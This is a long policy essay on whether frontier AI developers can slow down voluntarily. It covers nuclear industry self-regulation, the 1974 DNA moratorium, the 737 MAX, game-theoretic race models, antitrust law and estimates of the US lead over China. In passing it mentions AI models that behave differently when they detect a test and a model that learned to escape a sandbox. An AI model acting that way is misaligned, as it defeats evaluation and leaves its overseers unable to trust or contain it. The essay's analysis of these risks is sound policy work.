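In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, sets and enforces the minimum standards required by law. INPO's members promise to meet stricter standards and to correct the faults its inspectors find.

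The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) describes its methods in a chapter of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, published in May 2026. INPO has 22 members, including every organisation licensed to operate or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States. Each plant receives a major visit about every two years. The largest visits involve 18 to 25 experts, some on loan from other members' plants. They watch the staff at work, put operators through simulated emergencies and look for signs that managers put production before safety. INPO then scores the plant from 1 to 5 and reports the result to the company's chief executive.

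Members with bad INPO scores pay more for insurance. Members have told INPO to share its reports with their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which looks for problems that could make a plant harder to insure. The blogger Devanney argues that an American plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. If a company ignores INPO's findings, the head of INPO can take the matter to the company's chief executive and then to its board, and INPO can suspend the company's membership.

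The federal Price-Anderson Act also requires all reactor operators to contribute if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance. Each company therefore has a direct financial interest in how well the others run their reactors.

INPO cannot close a reactor itself, but a member that defies it risks attention from the NRC, which can. If INPO discovers that a plant has broken federal rules and the operator does not report it, INPO makes sure that the NRC finds out. King and Lenox write that INPO had twice given the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered the plant to shut down.

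INPO reports that American plants now perform at record levels. The typical plant can produce more than 93% of its maximum output, and radiation doses and industrial accidents are near their lowest ever. But INPO is describing its own success, and it is hard to tell how much of the improvement it caused. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare, and the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) mentions independent support from a 1998 MIT modelling study that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns.

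INPO can miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. INPO began special inspections for such leaks the following year. The public also cannot check INPO's work, because it keeps its plant reports confidential so that staff will speak frankly. This secrecy is easier to justify when a regulator sends its own inspectors to the same plants.

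The arrangement may not extend to new reactor companies, which resemble AI developers more than they resemble utilities. Camacho reported that by April 2026 only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactor designs had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Aalo Atomics, one of the other eight, said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework. Meanwhile the NRC plans fewer inspections, partly because its chair, Ho Nieh, considers the industry's safety culture so strong. He told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". If the new companies stay out, the NRC will be relying on an inspection system that does not cover them.

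### The pause in recombinant DNA research

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different sources. By 1974 some biologists feared that bacteria carrying such DNA might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. That July a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop the most dangerous experiments until they understood the hazards better.

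According to Time's *Doomsday*, the requested pause covered only experiments with animal tumour viruses and those that could make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Other genetic research continued. Berg's group also called for an international conference, which gave the pause a natural end. The conference took place in February 1975 at Asilomar in California, where biologists agreed on precautions under which most of the work could resume.

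Nobody was responsible for punishing scientists who ignored the letter, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that the moratorium was "universally observed", although many scientists protested against it. No inspectors verified this. However, academics build their careers by publishing results, so a secret experiment would have been of little use to them.

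Berg's group intended to rely on voluntary restraint only briefly. The encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference* lists its three recommendations as the moratorium, the conference and an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biology. Within two years, the voluntary pause led to rules with a penalty. The NIH issued guidelines in 1976, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia. Institutions that broke them could lose their NIH grants.

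The guidelines did not legally bind companies that took no NIH money. Commercial interest already existed at the time of the pause, and *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes a tension between safety concerns and business ambitions in early gene cloning. But the first biotechnology companies were only just forming, so hardly anyone lost revenue when biologists gave up certain experiments for about seven months.

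The moratorium is therefore good evidence that competitors can keep a short, specific pause without formal sanctions. It is much weaker evidence that they would keep a long pause, or one that costs companies billions of dollars.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aircraft makers in the United States need a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before an airline can fly a new model. But the FAA has too few engineers to examine every part, so Congress lets it delegate some of the certification work to manufacturers. At Boeing, employees on the company's payroll check its aircraft on the government's behalf.

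Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, an automatic system called MCAS pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Investigators for the House of Representatives blamed engineering failures, deception by Boeing and poor government oversight (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*). Boeing made faulty assumptions about how quickly pilots would react. Business Jet Traveler listed production pressure among the causes; Boeing was trying to catch up with a fuel-efficient rival from Airbus.

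The FAA had all the formal power it needed. It could have refused to certify the Boeing 737 MAX, and it grounded the aircraft after the second crash. But it lacked an independent view of the risk because it depended on Boeing for much of what it knew. Investigators for the Democratic majority on a House committee called this "regulatory capture", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

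The certification process checked whether an aircraft complied with the rules, and the 737 MAX did. "The problem is it was compliant and not safe, and people died," the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said in remarks quoted by Good Morning America. Delegation alone cannot explain the crashes, because the FAA had delegated this kind of work for decades while flying became much safer. Delegation becomes dangerous when a company is in a hurry and the regulator can no longer tell whether the company's answers are right.

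### The conditions for success

King and Lenox compare the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) with the chemical industry's Responsible Care program to explain why INPO worked better. INPO had fewer members, and utilities faced less competition. It was also backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which the political scientist Joseph Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

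Cheaters are easier to notice in a small group, and each member has a larger stake in the result. When one company's failure damages the others, members have a reason to care about each other's safety. Inspectors from the same industry know where to look for problems, which a general auditor may not. Sanctions matter because without them a company can benefit from the group's reputation while skipping the work. A regulator can deal with a member that the group cannot or will not discipline.

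Self-regulators can impose strong sanctions when the law supports them, as in the US securities industry. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, a private regulator that can fine them or bar them from the business. But strong sanctions do not guarantee good inspections. FINRA examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage and missed his enormous fraud.

Frontier AI meets these conditions only in part.

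| Condition | US nuclear operators | Frontier AI on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few members | Yes. INPO has 22 members, including every operator. | Partly. Six companies signed the Accord, but Microsoft, Amazon and foreign developers did not. |
| One member's accident hurts the others | Yes. Operators share both the public reaction and part of the cost. | Partly. An incident may bring rules for everyone, but rivals may also win the customers. |
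| Inspection by peers | Yes, about every two years. | No. Outside evaluators have worked at some companies by invitation, but rivals do not inspect each other. |
| Real sanctions | Yes. A bad score can raise insurance costs, and INPO can suspend a member. | No. The Accord has no penalties. |
| A regulator able to step in | Yes. The NRC can shut down a plant. | Partly. Officials have used export-control law against two models, but they have no general power to stop training. |

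AI companies could create some of the missing conditions themselves. For instance, they could set up a mutual insurer that charges a company more after a bad inspection, or lend engineers to an inspection body as utilities do. They would probably need protection from antitrust law to punish a member, and they would have to trust visiting engineers not to take secrets back to their own employers.

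Companies could not supply a government regulator themselves. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission considered a body like the nuclear industry's INPO for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said such a body would have to come in addition to strong federal regulation, Claims Journal (2010) reported. The Trump administration, by contrast, wants industry self-policing to take the place of some regulation.

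Four or five cases are too few to show how much each condition matters. The DNA moratorium held without inspections or formal penalties, and the 737 MAX crashed despite a regulator with strong powers. The conditions are best understood as making success more likely, particularly when a promise is expensive to keep for years.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The biggest difference is that AI companies gain from being first. In 1979 most American utilities sold electricity in their own territories at prices that regulators approved. A utility that closed a reactor for repairs lost money, but it did not lose its customers to a utility in another state, and nobody else gained a lasting technical lead. An AI company that stops training may lose customers to its competitors and give them a lasting technical lead.

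INPO has survived some competition among utilities. According to its chapter in the NRC's report, they now compete in certain places and still share safety information. But they joined INPO and accepted its inspections before that competition began, and competing to sell cheaper electricity is different from racing to build a new technology. Utilities can also describe a faulty valve without revealing much about their business, while an AI company may have to reveal how it trains its models in order to explain exactly how one learned to escape a sandbox.

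Nuclear inspectors also know what a well-run plant looks like because they have watched similar reactors operate for decades. AI evaluators must judge systems that may be only weeks old and that can behave differently when they detect a test. An INPO for AI could check that a company guards its model weights and reads its monitoring alerts, but its inspectors would not yet know how to certify that a model's goals are safe.

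Finally, outsiders would find it harder to tell whether the Accord was working. King and Lenox could expose the weakness of Responsible Care only because plants above a certain size had to report their toxic releases, whether or not they belonged to the programme. There is no comparable public record of break-ins by AI agents. Even with one, researchers would struggle to compare members with non-members, because nearly all the leading American developers have signed the Accord.

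## Whether one company can slow down while its rivals do not

The leading AI companies might all prefer a collective slowdown, but none wants to slow down alone. Social scientists call this a collective action problem. The employees who signed the July 2026 letter wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* in Tom's Hardware. How much that pressure prevents a company from slowing down alone depends on what the company would gain by racing and lose by waiting.

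### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two equally advanced companies, A and B, each choose whether to slow down or race. The table shows illustrative payoffs, which combine profit, safety and anything else the companies care about.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If company B slows down, company A gets 3 by slowing down and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing down and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A in either case, and B is in the same position, so they both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if they both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because a company that is certain its rival will slow down still does better by racing.

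A penalty for racing can solve this problem. With a penalty of 1.5, a company that races gets 2.5 instead of 4 if its rival slows down, and −0.5 instead of 1 if its rival also races. Slowing down is then better whatever the rival does, and if both companies slow down, neither incurs the penalty. Any penalty greater than 1 makes slowing down the better choice, because without a penalty racing gains a company exactly 1 whether its rival slows down or races.

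Sacks thinks the market already gives companies a reason to slow down. In a 13 September post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Amodei and Altman that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He added that customers punish unpredictable models, so trading some power for reliability was "simply good business". If he is right, a company can gain by slowing down alone. But liability and lost customers have to cost the company more than it gains by racing, and a company may not expect to pay for harm that nobody traces to it.

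Companies also make this choice repeatedly, so a rival can respond to cheating. Suppose each company values next month's payoff at 90% of this month's, and both race forever once one catches the other cheating. A cheater gets 4 a month until its rival notices after *k* months, then 1 a month. With later months discounted at that rate, its average payoff is 4 − 3 × 0.9^*k* a month, compared with 3 for keeping to the slower pace. A company therefore gains from cheating only if its rival takes 11 months or more to notice.

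Quick detection can therefore sustain a slowdown without a fine or a law, but only if a company that slowed down can still catch up with one that secretly kept racing. If a few months of secret racing won a permanent lead, the threat to race in response would deter nobody.

### When racing alone stops paying

The company that races also bears part of the accident risk. Suppose this lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. A now prefers to slow if B slows, because it gets 3 by slowing and 2 by racing, but it still prefers to race if B races.

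If both companies slow down, the situation is now stable, because neither gains by going back to racing alone. It is also stable if both race, so the companies could end up in either situation. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

In a stag hunt, trust can be enough to get both companies to slow down, without penalties. If A thinks B will slow with probability *q*, slowing is worth 3*q* to A and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, so slowing is better when *q* is above one half. Verification helps by raising A's confidence above that level.

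An accident might also hurt the company that slowed down. Suppose both companies lose an amount *L* from the original payoffs if either one races. If its rival is racing, a company gets 1 − *L* by racing and −*L* by slowing, so it still prefers to race however large *L* is. The danger alone therefore cannot end a race that both companies expect to continue. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly concludes that when the prize for coming first is large, companies may deploy early as if the risk did not exist.

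A larger shared loss does reduce how confident a company must be that its rival will slow down, though. A company should slow down if it thinks the probability that its rival will do so is above 1/*L*. That threshold is 50% if *L* is 2 and 10% if *L* is 10. Evidence about the danger can therefore help, even though it doesn't guarantee a slowdown.

Much of the dispute over voluntary pacing is about which model from game theory fits the companies' situation. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, they need a penalty for not slowing down, which favours a law. In a stag hunt, they need credible information about each other, which they might arrange themselves. Sacks describes a third case, in which slowing down is good business whatever rivals do.

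The companies' own statements do not settle whether they face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so," according to *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Amodei agreed that he would prefer that, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Their answers fit either game, because companies prefer mutual slowing to mutual racing in both. A more revealing test would be whether a company would keep a promise to slow down if it were sure that its rivals had slowed and that nobody would catch it racing.

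### What happens when companies can watch each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. Safety research advances at a constant rate, slower than full-speed development. A disaster can happen only if either company's technology gets ahead of safety research, and it would permanently end both companies' profits.

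The result depends on how fast the risk would build up. At low risk, the companies race. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are equilibria, meaning that neither company gains by changing its strategy alone. At high risk, only pacing is an equilibrium.

To illustrate what "high" might mean, suppose racing makes both companies' profits grow by 10% a year, safety research advances at half of full speed, and racing ahead of it brings a constant yearly risk of disaster. If both companies start level with safety research, they earn more by pacing than by racing when that risk is above about 5% a year. That 5% is the profit growth they give up by pacing, 10% × (1 − ½). They might still race at a somewhat higher risk if each expected the other to race.

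Companies in this model care only about their own profits. If they also cared about the people a disaster would hurt, pacing would be easier to sustain. Faster safety research also helps, because it lets companies grow more quickly without taking risks, but a race is still possible even when that research is very fast.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. When companies in the model can hide new capabilities until deployment, one that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Real AI companies use models internally before release, and Freedom Bunker (2026) cites unnamed people who claim that Anthropic and OpenAI hold unreleased models far more capable than those on sale. If so, a rival that watches only public releases would learn late that a race had started.

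In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model a race in which a company that stops cannot restart. They add uncertainty about whether the rival is rational enough ever to stop. If the companies have little trust in each other, both race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or never. With high trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever.

Better monitoring can backfire in that model. If a company can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped, it may be tempted to keep developing until the rival stops first. If both companies wait for proof, they can keep racing even though each would be willing to stop. Monitoring helps again once it is fast enough that a company gains almost nothing by waiting.

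### More rivals and more information

Frontier AI has more than two developers. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that additional rivals can make a disaster more likely. They also found, to their surprise, that the danger increases when rivals know more about their own and each other's capabilities.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models a race in which each company has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The company with the highest score wins the race, and its safety level determines the chance of avoiding a disaster.

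Suppose the leader's capability is 0.8, the runner-up's is 0.5, and both know this. If losing is as bad for them as a disaster, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, equal to its lead. If it chose a higher level, the runner-up could win by taking almost no precautions. At a safety level of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70%.

With more companies, the gap between the best two tends to be smaller, so the leader can't take as many precautions without falling behind. The table shows the average chance of disaster if each company's capability is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. As in the example, losing is treated as being as bad as a disaster.

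| Number of companies | Nobody knows any company's capability, including its own | Everyone knows every company's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

These percentages follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts. The risks are so high partly because these companies would accept almost any danger to avoid losing.

Information about rivals reduces safety here because each company chooses its safety level only once. A leader that knows its rival is close behind lowers its safety level, and the rival has no later chance to reward restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, companies can respond to what they see, so openness helps. What they learn also matters, since proof that a rival is keeping to an agreed pace makes slowing safer, while news that the rival has nearly caught up may make it riskier.

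### Google's releases and Anthropic's share price

Google did not visibly slow down in autumn 2026. It released its flagship Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November, the cheaper Hydrogen on 12 November and the mid-tier Neon on 18 November, according to Jagran Josh's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon to Replace Argon* (2026). Neon was the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. Around the same time, OpenAI stopped some training for 11 days and Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model.

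These releases are weak evidence that Google was taking advantage of its rivals' restraint. Google had already trained the models, so the release dates do not show how fast it was training their successors. It also limited a cybersecurity version of Neon to trusted defenders. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, the day before Carbon came out. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn, who manages Anthropic's research products, told CNBC in a remark that Freedom Bunker reproduced.

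Google was also slightly behind. Jagran Josh reported that Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines the results of several tests, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62, Neon 61 and Carbon 60. In the pacing strategy that Fudenberg and Koh describe, a company that is behind races to catch up while the leader waits for safety research. Google's behaviour in November is consistent with both that strategy and ignoring the call to slow down. A clearer test would be whether Google slowed down after catching up.

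Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are only a few months apart, which limits how long any of them can wait. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up about half its lead, and two such delays or a single 90-day wait would use up all of it. Amodei has a reason to stress how close the race is, because it makes Anthropic's sacrifice look large, but the index scores also suggest a close race.

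Anthropic has given up part of a lead before without falling behind permanently. Amodei claims that the company probably lost much of a several-month lead by withholding the Mythos models, according to a Reuters report that Freedom Bunker cited. Even if he is right, Anthropic still had the highest score on the index in November. The effect of the latest delay will be visible only in 2027, when the next Claude arrives later than it otherwise would have.

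Investors did not punish the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, to $106.45, WPXI reported. This counts against the claim that the stock market automatically punishes any company that slows down, but one day's move proves little about why the shares rose:

- Anthropic had been listed only since 19 November, so there was almost no record of how much its shares normally move in a day.
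- The company's prospectus had already disclosed a delay in pretraining, so investors may have taken it into account before they bought.
- Amodei published his proposals for legislation on the same day. Investors may have liked the prospect of a law that would also slow Anthropic's rivals.
- The shares might have risen even more without the delay.

A better test would subtract the change in similar companies' share prices that day and cover several delays at different companies. It would still measure how investors expect a delay to affect profits, which are only part of the payoff.

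A company that slows down alone can also gain benefits that the illustrative payoff of 0 leaves out. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own account, and a practice that attracts researchers may set a company back much less than a long delay would. But if staff and customers reward restraint, a company loses less by slowing down first.

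### What antitrust law allows

Companies in a prisoner's dilemma could agree to slow down together and punish any that broke the agreement, but in the United States that could be illegal. Courts interpret Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 as prohibiting agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A classic example is an agreement between competitors to produce less. The government can sue or, in serious cases, bring criminal charges, and private parties can recover three times the losses they prove.

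Section 1 covers agreements, so a company that decides independently to slow down does not violate it. Good intentions are a weak defence for companies that decide together. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a rule that barred engineers from competing on price before a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that price competition would encourage cheap, careless work and endanger the public.

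The Court rejected this defence. It held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so an industry could not justify suppressing it by arguing that competition was dangerous. Only Congress could make that exception. AI companies that agreed to limit their models' capabilities for safety would face much the same objection.

The ruling still allows cooperation that does not suppress competition. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said companies could generally exchange technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* argues that this is a useful model for sharing information about dangers found in AI systems, but that it may not cover coordination on the pace of development. The table applies these distinctions to frontier AI.

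| What the companies do | Likely position under antitrust law |
|---|---|
| One company slows down by its own decision | Lawful |
| Rivals share signs of attacks, model flaws, incident reports or defences | Usually lawful if they leave out prices, output and business plans |
| Rivals test models together or write common safety standards | Often lawful if the work has a real safety purpose and does not shut out competitors |
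| Rivals agree on release dates, training budgets or the pace of development | High risk, even if safety is the reason |
| Rivals jointly ask Congress for a speed limit | Generally lawful |

The legal risk of a shared standard depends on what it requires. A shared method for testing whether a model can build a weapon leaves each company free to decide what to do with the result, but a shared rule against training any model above a certain score restricts what each company can produce. At the standards meetings they have promised to hold, the Accord's signatories could therefore discuss test methods with less legal risk than if they discussed OpenAI's proposed limits on capability.

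Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department in advance, and the department may reply with a business review letter stating whether it currently expects to challenge the plan. *What To Know As DOJ Antitrust Biz Review Letters Return* (Phelan, Folio and Worth, 2026) reported in August that the department had revived the practice. A favourable letter might persuade a court, but it does not stop states or private parties from suing.

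### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei asked the government in September for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but Altman wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before giving the public more confidence in its safety (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

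They may have had different kinds of discussion in mind. The law already leaves room for companies to exchange information about dangerous model behaviour, but Amodei also wanted them to discuss how fast they develop AI.

Sacks accused the companies of wanting to form a cartel, which gave them no reason to expect a waiver. This was not a formal refusal, since he advises the president and does not enforce antitrust law. He also told the companies to go ahead and slow down. In the post that Townhall reproduced, he suggested that the simplest way to avoid superintelligence was for the two companies to "agree not to build it". Anthropic and OpenAI could each lawfully decide not to build it, but an agreement between them could violate Section 1.

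FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson was hostile to an antitrust exemption. Giving his personal opinion, he said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an exemption at once. He feared the combination would protect established companies from new competitors. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who enforced antitrust law under Biden, also saw no need for an exemption. Kanter argued that the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety, Mondaq reported.

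The Justice Department was more open to talking. Stanley Woodward, who oversees its antitrust division, said on 17 September that the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 guidance for AI. He added that any frontier company that wanted a meeting would get one, but that none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by 7 October companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. That is a larger request than Amodei's narrow waiver.

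On 18 September, without waiting for the government to decide, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's xAI, which the suit calls SpaceXAI, in a federal court in California. They claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly endorsed Amodei's essay on 12 September, and that slower progress makes paid subscriptions less valuable. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The Supreme Court used much the same reasoning when it ruled against the engineers.

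The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own and that companies may lobby for regulation or an exemption, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). Their difficulty is proving an agreement, because executives who say they share a goal have not necessarily promised each other anything. Google's releases in November also make a working agreement to slow down look less likely. Still, the suit gives companies a reason to be careful about promising to slow down if their rivals do, the kind of promise that could build trust in a stag hunt.

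The Justice Department's latest guidance on AI, issued on 3 December, concerns how companies comply with existing law. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that it "creates no new legal obligations" and that the department does not want to be a "general regulator" of AI. The guidance also states that unplanned AI behaviour does not by itself make a company criminally liable, which limits how far criminal law can penalise racing.

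As of 4 December the government had not announced a waiver. Congress could make a waiver unnecessary by legally limiting the pace of development, because companies would then not have to agree on a limit with their competitors. A fine for breaking the limit that was larger than what companies could gain by racing would also supply the penalty they lack in a prisoner's dilemma.

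## Whether a US slowdown would give China the lead

A US law could hold every American developer to the same pace, but it would not bind Chinese developers. The administration's main objection to a slowdown is that the US will lose its lead if American companies slow down and Chinese companies don't. Whether that is right depends on how long the lead is and whether Chinese developers could keep up their present speed if the American companies they learn from slowed down.

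### Estimates of the lead

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one capability index. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model so far and measures how much earlier the best American model had about the same score. It found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. The newest models in the comparison date from December 2025.

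Epoch AI has more recently compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which people can use only through services the developer controls. It estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so the gap between the countries may have narrowed too, although the comparison does not measure that gap directly.

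In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models on hacking. Zhipu's open model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It cautioned that the result does not predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April.

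The lead looks much smaller in Stanford University's AI Index, which puts the best Chinese model only 2.7% behind the best American one (The Next Web, 2026). Rogelberg (2026) concluded that China has "nearly erased" America's lead in AI. The Stanford figure and the other estimates can both be right, because two models with similar scores may still be half a year of work apart.

In December the newsletter ChinaTalk published the most detailed analysis of what a US slowdown would do to Chinese AI. The analysis puts China six to seven months behind but suggests that the true US lead is about two months longer. Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so comparing release dates understates the gap.

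| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, models up to December 2025 | Best Chinese and best American models on a general index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models on a general index | 4 months on average |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Open-weight and closed models on hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Stanford, April 2026 | Scores of the best Chinese and American models | 2.7% |
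| Sacks, June 2026 | His own judgement of the US lead | 6 to 9 months |
| ChinaTalk, December 2026 | Chinese and American models overall | 6 to 7 months, or 13 to 14 if China could not follow US work |

The measured gaps in months all give the time since American models were as good as Chinese models are now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, contrasts this with a forward-looking gap, the time a follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The forward-looking gap is the one that matters for a slowdown, but it is harder to estimate because it depends on how fast Chinese developers will advance.

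### The simple arithmetic

Suppose the lead is seven months and Chinese companies keep advancing at the speed American companies have kept until now. If US developers work at a fraction *s* of their normal speed for *t* months, the remaining lead is:

7 − *t* × (1 − *s*) months

With a full stop (*s* = 0), the lead shrinks by a month every month and is gone after seven. At half speed it lasts 14 months, and at 80% of normal speed it lasts almost three years. A six-week stop would reduce it to about 5.6 months. Anthropic's pretraining delay should shorten the lead by less than a six-week stop would, because Anthropic kept working on its existing models and its American rivals did not stop.

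Amodei accepts this reasoning. In a passage from his September essay, quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, he writes that the US lead over authoritarian countries limits how far democracies can slow down. If they slow down more than this lead allows, he expects projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party to pull ahead.

Many rules would reduce the US lead very little. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes requirements to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers and test for dangerous abilities as "relatively cheap asks". Losing the lead becomes a serious objection only when a law delays training or research by months.

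### How Chinese developers follow American ones

According to ChinaTalk, some of China's speed comes from American work, so a US slowdown would slow China as well. This is its main correction to the simple arithmetic, which treats Chinese speed as fixed. ChinaTalk calls this reliance "drafting", after the cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader.

The best-known way to benefit from following closely is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a more capable one. Chinese developers can also avoid failed experiments by copying techniques that American companies have already shown to work. If they wait a few months, they can buy the same training data and practice tasks for much less. They can read published US research, and spies may steal unpublished work.

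ChinaTalk starts its estimate of these effects with calculations by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. IFP calculates that the top US laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. That advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, judging by how capability has grown with computing power in the past. IFP estimates that distillation shortens the lead by about 6.5 months, which brings it close to the one Epoch AI measured.

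Chinese models are therefore about half a year better than China's own computing power would explain. If Chinese developers lost every way of following US developers, ChinaTalk expects them to fall back to 13 or 14 months behind. The forward-looking gap would then be the same, so a complete US stop could last about twice as long as simple arithmetic would indicate before China drew level.

That is an upper limit, because Chinese developers could still copy American models already on sale during a stop, and they have not yet learned everything they can from them. The 6.5-month figure is also rough. It relies on scarce evidence, such as experiments in which the Chinese company DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones, and ChinaTalk notes that other estimates vary widely.

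### If the law limited computing power or automated research

ChinaTalk's first scenario is a law that restricts the resources American companies can put into AI development, for example by capping computing power or limiting the use of AI to automate research. The author expects the US would lose a good part of its lead, but probably not all of it.

Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computing power needed for the last one. If 16 times the computing power, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth 3.25 months. A company that gave up half its computing power would therefore lose 3.25 months of its lead over a rival with no access to its work, not half the lead.

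The table extends this to the whole country. The effect on the lead depends on how much Chinese developers could still gain by following US developers, so the table shows what happens if they keep recovering half of the gap and if they keep recovering a full 6.5 months.

| US computing power kept | Advantage over China | Lead from computing power alone | Lead if following recovers half | Lead if following recovers 6.5 months |
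|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| A quarter | 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | None |

These figures are illustrative and assume that the past relation between computing power and capability continues. Recovering half seems more realistic for a large cut, since a follower has less to copy when the leader is only slightly ahead. Even then, the lead would keep shrinking if the American cap stayed fixed while Chinese computing power grew, so a cap would need a date or a condition for raising it.

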